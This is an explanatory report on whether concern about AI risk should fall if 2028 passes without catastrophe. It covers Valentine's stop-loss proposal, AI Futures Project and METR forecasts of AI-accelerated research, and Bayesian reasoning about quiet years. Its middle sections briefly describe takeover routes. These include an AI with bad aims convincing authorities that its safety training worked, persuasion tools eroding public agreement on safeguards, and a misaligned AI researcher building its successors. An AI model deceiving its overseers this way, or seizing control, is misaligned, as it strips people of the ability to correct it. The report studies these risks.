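# Should concern about AI risk fall if no catastrophe is expected by 2028?

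## The argument for reconsidering in 2028, and the terms it depends on

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry, among other things, that a very capable system could kill people on a huge scale or take control of the future from humans. They disagree about how likely that is and when it could happen. Timing got much more attention after April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a narrative of how the next few years might go. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, summarised the story as human-level AI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030.

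A forecast with a year in its title can be checked when that year is over. Two months after one such forecast appeared, the LessWrong forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people worried about AI should stop and reconsider if January 2028 looked much like the middle of 2025. Others go further and argue that concern, and the urgency of policy, should fall if forecasters expect no catastrophe by 2028, or if 2028 ends without one. ("By 2028" means by the end of that year, except where a source means something else.) Whether any of these conclusions follows depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

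### Timelines and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A single year is a poor way to give one, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and leaves some for "never". The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The early tail is the probability placed on dates well before the median, for example the first 10%.

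Suppose she gives the milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2031. She does not expect it by 2028 in the ordinary sense, because she thinks it probably will not happen by then. But a 25% chance is high enough to plan for, as it would be with a house fire. People who argue about 2028 often switch between using "expect" to mean "think more likely than not" and using it to mean "think likely enough to plan for".

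The spread is wide for reasons that more data will not quickly remove. One, according to *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that nobody knows how AI progress will behave once AI research talent far exceeds the computing power available to it. Progress could stall for lack of hardware, or it could accelerate extremely sharply. The same post lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the things that might make the dates later.

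Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. A report from the foundation Open Philanthropy defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. The researcher Ajeya Cotra prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which she defines as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) cites her definition and treats it as the standard one at the time. A system could meet one of these tests years before the other, so two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree. These differences easily mislead laypeople. A commenter under Valentine's post pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus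 then showed January 2027 for "weakly general AI", and that people kept citing this as evidence that experts expected human-level AI within a few years.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the gravest warnings are about superintelligence, and AGI matters to them mainly as the stage before it. There is a separate dispute about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, though Open Philanthropy notes that writers measure it from different starting points.

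Catastrophe needs a definition too, since much of the debate uses the looser word "doom". In *Varieties of doom*, an essayist who used to put his own probability of doom at 12% writes that the figure never matched any particular belief he held, because the word combined several different ideas. In this report, a catastrophe means mass death caused by AI, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Near-term harms, such as cyberattacks, fraud and job loss, are those that AI causes now or could cause with systems that are already foreseeable. They could do a great deal of damage in a year without amounting to a catastrophe.

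### Milestones, points of no return and visible harm

Even with the terms fixed, "when will it happen?" could refer to at least three dates: when an AI system first becomes able to do some stated thing, when people can no longer change course, and when anyone reading the news would know that something terrible had happened.

*AI 2027* places the harm about three years after the milestone, but its title gives the milestone's date, so a reader who remembers only the title will expect a disaster in 2027. Newspapers have also confused the two. When Kokotajlo later pushed back his forecast of when AI systems would write software on their own, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The headline had some basis, because in his account autonomous coding speeds up AI development and so leads to superintelligence, but he had moved the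 date of a capability.

The point of no return is harder to see, and Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that it is the date that matters. He defined it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years before superhuman AGI is in use or the world economy takes off. He reasoned that people choosing a career with a long training period need to know whether they will still be able to reduce the risk once trained, and they cannot learn this from the date of the disaster.

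Kokotajlo explains more fully in his essay on GDP why the dates can differ. AI systems would gain certain abilities, businesses would spend some years putting them to use, and faster economic growth would then appear in the statistics. AI would also lead to a point of no return after some delay, but that delay may be different, and so may the abilities involved. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the two will arrive together.

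He then lists ways in which the point of no return could come first. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. A system costing a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction. Building factories and displacing established firms takes years, while a seizure of power can be quick; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Some routes involve no force. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer agree on safeguards. Or an AI system with bad aims might need only to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked, when many respected people already believed it. He cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and this would have been very hard to reverse, yet world economic growth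 did not really pick up until around 1850.

These arguments are mostly a list of possibilities, and Kokotajlo calls them inconclusive. He allows that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates, and he warns against relying heavily on the historical analogy. He also expects that the point of no return would probably be a gradual loss of influence over an extended period rather than a single day. But several of his cases are plausible, which is enough to support the claim that the dates can differ.

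A catastrophe could occur by 2028 without visible harm, because the definition includes permanent loss of control, which people could in principle fail to notice at the time. A worried person can therefore always say that the absence of visible harm proves nothing. That may be true, but Valentine was objecting to warnings that no possible observation could count against.

### Valentine's stop-loss order

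Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, thought it would be healthy for the community to seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today". He said he could not define that phrase precisely and asked readers to help. He explicitly did not want anyone to change course in 2025. He saw some momentum behind *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that he had ordered himself.

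Valentine compared the post to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a holding if its price falls to a set level. The investor decides beforehand because, once the price is falling, there is always some reason to hold on a little longer. He guessed that in 2028 people in the AI debate would likewise say that timelines had turned out slightly longer than they thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. He wanted anyone to be able to link then to a text written 31 months earlier.

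Valentine's argument drew on a friend's comparison of talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He did not deny that AI had advanced, but said that the alarm always seemed to be rising while the predicted catastrophe never came. His parents had told him about the disasters predicted in their own youth, such as unbreathable air by the 1970s and a population collapse before the end of the century, and they saw each later scare, from the millennium bug to the Mayan calendar, as more of the same. His father thought that people who cannot face their own deaths project that fear onto the world, and then need the problem to be existential more than they need it solved.

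Valentine offered his own variant, which we can call the distress hypothesis. Suppose that many very intelligent people carry a pain from infancy, before they had words or even a sense of separate objects. They cannot recognise it as pain because it affects how they see everything, so they express it by describing the world as horrifying. When such people gather and confirm one another's horror, each feels partly heard but never comforted, and their descriptions get worse. The process is harder to spot when the facts support their fears. If someone suggests that the mood has a source of its own, the others can end the discussion by replying, correctly, that the danger is real.

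Valentine said in the comments that he mainly wanted to know whether predictions of doom spread because they are frightening as well as because they are well supported. He said childhood trauma was just the mechanism he found most plausible. Nate Showell suggested instead that the end of the world gives people a good excuse to ignore their smaller problems. Another commenter thought that people with no shared hope find some fellowship in fearing the same thing. Valentine argued that, on any of these accounts, good arguments for the danger do not settle whether fear helps the predictions spread, since a distressed community could have good arguments too. He also accepted that distress in the people who give a warning does not make the warning false.

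Another part of his case would hold even if the hypothesis failed. For about two decades, he wrote, the community's basic strategy had been to frighten people into giving money, recruiting others or doing research. He argued that fear is useful in a burning house but a poor guide in one that is sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay afraid for that long, and the occupants end up exhausted as well as trapped. He blamed prolonged fear for burnout, contempt towards outsiders and a readiness to let ends justify means. He also doubted that the strategy had worked, and suggested that some of the effort had sped AI up. His example was the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation from the same community, which arguably helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. Most of all, he missed having a picture of a good future to work towards. The community had a vague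 one in 2011, and he thought nothing had replaced it.

He did not deny the risk. "I think there's a real concern," he wrote. When a reader objected that dangerous technology would be no less worth preventing in 2028, he agreed and added that his best guess was that the degree of doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated".

It is less clear what would trigger Valentine's order. At the start of the post, the condition is that 2028 feels much like 2025. Later, it is that 2028 brings more signs of "increasing direness" than of doom itself, and in the comments he said that he had never expected things to look fine. These conditions can conflict. Suppose that by January 2028 AI has become far more capable and alarm has risen with it, but no catastrophe has happened. The order would not apply under the first condition, because 2028 would not feel like 2025, but it would apply under the second. Valentine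 also noted that a widely read prediction can change what people do, so if *AI 2027* failed, its defenders could say that it failed because it had worked as a warning. He asked for signs, agreed in advance, that would distinguish such a success from a plain mistake.

Valentine gave up part of the proposal during the discussion. Oliver Habryka, a regular on the forum, told him that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Valentine replied that he had not known this, and later wrote that he had made some wrong assumptions and that setting a date everyone would accept was much harder than he had thought. He still called for some earlier test, saying that a prediction nobody can check for a decade starts to sound like astrology.

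### Relax now, or relax later

In wider use the appeal to 2028 takes two forms, and they rest on different things. One starts from a forecast, and its conclusion applies today:

1. Forecasters do not expect an AI catastrophe by the end of 2028.
2. Concern and policy urgency today should match the danger that forecasters expect by the end of 2028.
3. So concern and policy urgency should fall today.

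This argument, "relax now", depends on premise 2, which ignores any danger after 2028. That would be reasonable if the later danger were small, or if all the work on it could safely wait. Premise 1 also has to mean that the chance is very low. If it means only that the chance is under one half, the forecaster's 25% satisfies it.

The other form waits for the year to pass and starts from what people then observe:

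1. If those who warn of catastrophe are right about the danger, then by the end of 2028 there would probably have been a catastrophe, or plain signs of one on its way.
2. 2028 ends with neither.
3. So those who warned were probably wrong about the danger itself, as well as about its date.
4. So concern and policy urgency should fall at that point.

This argument, "relax later", depends on Premise 1, that the danger, if real, would have become evident by 2028. Without that premise, an uneventful 2028 might mean only that the forecasters had the wrong year.

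Someone can hold either view and reject the other. A person might think it reckless to relax in 2026 because of a forecast, and still regard 2028 as a fair test. Valentine was close to that position, since he declined to challenge the focus on doom in 2025 and relied entirely on the later check. His conclusion was also milder than step 4, because he wanted people to stop and examine where their alarm came from, which might or might not leave them less worried. His check also falls in January 2028, almost a year before the end of the period that "relax later" covers. The gap matters because Kokotajlo, in the same thread, put his own median for AGI at the end of 2028. By his estimate at the time, the check would have come before AGI was even as likely as not to have arrived.

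In June 2025, Habryka objected that most people worried about AI had never predicted anything terrible by 2028, so its absence could hardly count against them. Another commenter on Valentine's post argued that if 2028 looks much like 2025, that would be a reason to expect superintelligence later, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. A different objection is that a single level of concern combines near-term harms and long-term catastrophe, which have different causes and different evidence. On this view, people should assess the two separately, because what happens with one in 2028 need not settle how much to worry about the other.

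## What forecasters expect by the end of 2028

"Relax now" begins with the premise that forecasters do not expect an AI catastrophe by the end of 2028. Few forecasters have given a probability for such a catastrophe. They usually publish a date by which they expect AI to have some capability, and readers have to infer the danger from that. Forecasters have moved these dates considerably since 2025, first later and then earlier, with the sharpest change in November 2026.

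### The AI Futures Project's revisions

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors thought events would probably move more slowly than in their story. A member of the team explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The team member suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events happen faster in it than in about four out of five possible futures.

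In forecasts of this kind, the most likely year often comes before the median, the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, and those late possibilities make the median later. An author can set a story in 2027 because it is the most likely single year and still think the milestone will probably take longer.

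Kokotajlo's June 2025 comment under Valentine's post, which gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028, was consistent with this. In December 2025 the project published a quantitative model with later dates. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI system that an AI company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep, if the alternative were to stop using AI to write software. The project expects this milestone before AGI, so Kokotajlo's date for AGI had moved later by more than the one year between the end of 2028 and late 2029.

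About three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became mid-2028 and Lifland's became mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought the horizon doubled about every 5.5 months, but now estimated 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

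Kokotajlo also changed his view of how long a task a model would need to handle, with 80% reliability, before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut the length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had impressed him. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by a little over six months. The change was a judgement about what the job requires, which no test had measured.

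The two forecasters had also compared real events with *AI 2027* and found them moving, on average, at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. But that average came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of the prediction by the project's own scoring. In the spring of 2026, a sceptic could fairly say that the most important part of the scenario had not happened.

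In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Less than three months after the August report, the group concluded that the speedup had probably reached that level.

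### What METR found at Anthropic

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to find out whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of the acceleration came from its own AI. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

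From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests and sometimes did. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

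METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, so that it could include models the company never sold. After October 2025 the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made roughly two years' progress at the old rate in one year.

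The unreleased models affect this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had estimated when it published its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The newer models make that argument much harder to defend.

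The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because comparing the sizes of improvements between models requires an assumption about how much harder the hard questions are than the easy ones. Different assumptions give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmarks alone cannot establish a doubling.

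METR's overall conclusion also rests on non-public evidence. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They limited the claim to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, and were unsure how far it applies to vaguer work.

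METR listed reasons for error in both directions. The index might exaggerate progress because it favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look impressive. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had at times understated how much models improved in real use.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

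A faster pace is alarming mainly if AI is causing it, because better models would then speed up work on their successors. A burst of hiring or one good idea need not lead to another. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, was not the cause. It thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

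The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. By Brinsa's account, one researcher said that setting up an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged staff from trying some experiments, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing power, or turn out to be useless.

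In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that the employees' figure may be close to correct. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument starts from the doubling. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains researchers have found. If compute grows no faster than before, the efficiency gains must grow two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

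Finding those gains takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. To find efficiency gains two to three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times the labour. The researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten times the labour. She compares this to a place where each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

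Her calculation shows why a doubling of the overall pace would be a bigger change than it sounds. But it starts from METR's figure and assumes that AI is responsible, so it isn't separate evidence that the doubling happened. Her figure of ten and the employees' figure of twelve are both rough, so their agreement is suggestive at most.

Faster progress has other possible explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on actual research tasks as flat. If benchmark scores rise while performance on a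 company's own research problems does not, the speed-up may be narrower than the index implies. However, Naam wrote before METR's report and about a different company.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up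 the research.

Anthropic's earlier public statements leaned toward understatement, although a sceptic might suspect it of exaggerating because it was about to sell shares to the public. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused. In November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had.

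There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated. METR's considered judgement is that the pace doubled, and METR saw far more evidence than its critics did. The new forecasts depend heavily on how much AI contributed, which is the hardest part for anyone else to check.

### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the project's forecasters now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ("top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

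They took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7. *AI 2027* had placed that speed-up five months later, so on this measure actual progress had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it.

If the true acceleration was 1.3, at the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the same calculation would give a much smaller effect, with AI multiplying the pace by only 1.24. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a forecaster like him would have had little reason to change any forecast dates.

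Lifland and colleagues estimated their date in several ways. They extended the recent trend in "research taste", roughly an AI system's skill at choosing what to try, and got July or September 2027. Extending the rise in employees' self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. A graph from Anthropic of how much of its research AI had automated pointed to late 2027. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the multiplier to be 1.2 in May, because the futures that fitted both figures had slower growth.

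Most of the methods give a date in 2027, but they are less independent than they appear because their main inputs, including METR's estimate and the employees' own impressions, come from a single company. The full model also calls for caution. In August, Kokotajlo's version assigned less than a 4% chance to the observation now used as its starting point. Either the observation is wrong or the model was, and the forecasters could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed. They did not adopt its February date as their own.

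The forecast also assumes that companies don't slow down. The forecasters want them to pause, or at least to slow down a great deal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow its work. Anyone who thinks such calls might succeed has reason to expect the milestone later than the forecast implies. Even without a slowdown, "probably in 2027" allows for a later date.

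### Forecasters with later dates

Not all researchers who worry about the same dangers have agreed with these dates. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gave the company some credit for making a prediction but thought it was unlikely to come true. Anthropic had described powerful AI in several places, but never in a form that was easy to check, so he first had to make the prediction more precise.

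In 2026, larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates. On 26 July, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The forecast for "weakly general AI" was nineteen months later than it had been in June 2025.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when they expected AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Neither the institute nor Metaculus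 had access to METR's November findings.

The main capability forecasts are these:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Probability or median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | AGI | 50% by end of 2028 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | None stated |
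| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median early 2032 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | None stated |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, on a demanding definition | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the same definition | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
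| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Apparently the same |

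The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. A SAR needs only to be good at AI research, while the institute's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every office job, including those that nobody has tried hard to automate. But TED-AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, and a 35–65% chance of it before 2028 is very hard to reconcile with a median of 2050, so the forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability.

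### Forecasts of harm

Every date in the table is for an AI capability. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a SAR reliably pursue its developers' intended aims, and that letting a SAR with other aims build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. But they give probabilities only for the milestones, not for a catastrophe by a stated year.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold is only useful if models cross it before the danger is high. The low-risk judgement applies to the models Anthropic had in mid-2026,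 and the models of 2028 will be different.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the nearest thing to a forecast of mass death from AI by 2028. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer for the years up to 2030 was well below 1% in both groups, but for the period up to 2100 it was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The same people could therefore expect no such catastrophe by 2030 and still see a serious danger over the century. However, they answered before the release of ChatGPT, and the question did not cover a loss of control in which people survive.

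Other forecasts of harm measure time from the arrival of a technology instead of using calendar years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *My views on "doom"* (2023) that he saw a 20% chance of most humans dying within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Working out what he would expect by 2028 also requires a forecast of when such AI will be built.

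The two kinds of forecast can be combined into a rough estimate. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the November range, and Christiano's 20% applies once it exists, the chance of mass death is 10%. That risk is spread over the ten years after TED-AI arrives, most of which lie beyond 2028. If a quarter of it fell before the end of 2028, the chance by then would be 2.5%. No forecaster has endorsed this figure, and someone who starts from a median of 2050 would get a far smaller one. A pessimist who thinks such a system would almost certainly take control within months would get something close to 50%. The blogger thezvi is closer to the pessimist, since he thinks that if AI starts improving itself this quickly, it is likely to kill everyone.

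If "not expected" means "less likely than not", most forecasters would accept the premise, and many who think a SAR will arrive in 2027 probably would too. The only people who would reject it are those who expect very early dates and are nearly certain that disaster would follow at once. The argument for relaxing now depends on the stronger claim that the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2028 is very low. The 2022 panel believed that, and forecasters who expect AGI in the 2040s can reasonably believe it today. Someone who accepts the November forecast cannot reasonably believe it unless they also think such systems would be safe or the harm would take years to follow.

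## How much an uneventful 2028 should change the estimate of risk

The other argument, "relax later", is that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that people who warned of catastrophe were wrong about the danger as well as its date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence would be.

In its simplest form, Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a smoke alarm sounds in 90% of fires and on 3% of evenings without a fire, the ratio is 30, so hearing it multiplies the odds of a fire by 30. If the battery is flat, the alarm stays silent whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the silence is no reason to feel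 safer. The effect of an uneventful 2028 on the estimate of risk therefore depends on how much more probable such a year is if AI is harmless than if it is dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone divides her belief among three hypotheses. She gives 30% to "danger soon", which means that companies will, within a few years, build AI able to cause a catastrophe, and may well fail to control it. She gives 40% to "danger later", which means that the same problem arises in the 2030s or afterwards, and 30% to "no serious danger". She puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 at 20% under "danger soon", 1% under "danger later" and zero under "no serious danger".

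When 2028 ends without a catastrophe, she multiplies her starting belief in each hypothesis by the chance of no catastrophe under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table also shows the results if she instead observes that there is no superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by that date. She puts the chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 at 90% under "danger soon" and 20% under each of the other hypotheses.

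| Hypothesis | Starting belief | Chance of no catastrophe | Belief after no catastrophe | Chance of no SAR | Belief after no SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger soon | 30% | 80% | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Danger later | 40% | 99% | 42% | 80% | 54% |
| No serious danger | 30% | 100% | 32% | 80% | 41% |
| Total belief in danger | 70% | | 68% | | 59% |

An uneventful 2028 lowers her total belief in serious danger by two percentage points. The drop is small because, even under "danger soon", a quiet 2028 was four times as likely as a catastrophe. If half of all catastrophes would go unnoticed at first, as a loss of control might, her belief would fall only to 69%.

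The missing SAR has a much bigger effect, but mostly on when she expects danger. Her probability of "danger soon" falls from 30% to about 5%, while "danger later" rises to 54%. Her total probability of danger therefore falls only to about 59%, and she ends up mainly worried about the 2030s.

Even the fall to 59% depends on how the example pairs speed with danger. The example has no hypothesis in which a SAR arrives soon and is easy to control, though someone could well believe that. Suppose she split her 30% for "no serious danger" into a fast version and a slow version, in the same proportions as the dangerous ones. If no SAR then arrived in the expected time, her total belief in danger would stay at exactly 70%. She has some reason to pair speed with danger, because fast progress leaves less time for safety work. But a missed milestone can then reassure her only to the extent that her worry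 was about speed.

Some commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* reasoned this way. One wrote that if AI had not produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, his probability that current methods would scale to superintelligence would drop from about 80% to about 70%. That implies he thought the absence of such a paper was about 1.7 times as likely if the methods would not scale as if they would. The update is modest, and it concerns whether current methods will work rather than how dangerous superintelligence would be. Random Developer, who works with language models professionally, called 2028 a terrible year for revising beliefs because "AI Doom" and "AI fizzle" predicted many of the same things for the next few years, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

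### Who would have to change their minds

A shortcut gives the first result in the table directly. If a catastrophe can happen only when the danger is real, the new belief in danger is

(D − c) / (1 − c)

where D is the old belief in danger and c is the overall chance the person gave to a catastrophe by the end of 2028. In the example D is 70% and c is 6.4%, which gives 68%.

The result depends heavily on c, the probability given to a catastrophe by 2028. Someone who starts out 70% confident that AI is seriously dangerous would drop to 69% after an uneventful 2028 if they had given a catastrophe the 2.5% chance estimated earlier, and to 40% if they had given it 50%. A forecaster who started at 90% and gave a catastrophe an 80% chance would drop to 50%. Her estimate would fall so far that "relax later" would be a fair demand to make of her.

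She could avoid lowering her estimate only if she had been certain of the danger beforehand. If D is 100%, the formula gives 100% whatever the value of c, so she would conclude that she had the wrong date and carry on as before. Valentine was right to object to people who reason like this. But their mistake is starting at 100%, which would also keep them from lowering their estimate after an uneventful 2040.

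Other people can use a failed forecast to judge how far to trust the forecaster. Suppose an onlooker trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a catastrophe by 2028 an 80% chance while the other gives it 2%. If no catastrophe happens, the onlooker should put about 83% of her trust in the second forecaster and 17% in the first, because the second forecast made that outcome about five times as probable. She would then have good reason to ignore the first forecaster's next date, but not to dismiss a third person who had expected trouble in the 2030s all along.

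Few of the people who warn about AI risk believe the first premise of "relax later", that a real danger would probably have become evident by the end of 2028. The end of 2028 is a serious test of the dates given by the November 2026 forecasters, unless companies deliberately slow down before then.

### Hazard rates

The three hypotheses divide the future into two periods, soon and later. A hazard rate is more detailed because it gives the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. How this rate changes over time determines how reassuring a few quiet years should be.

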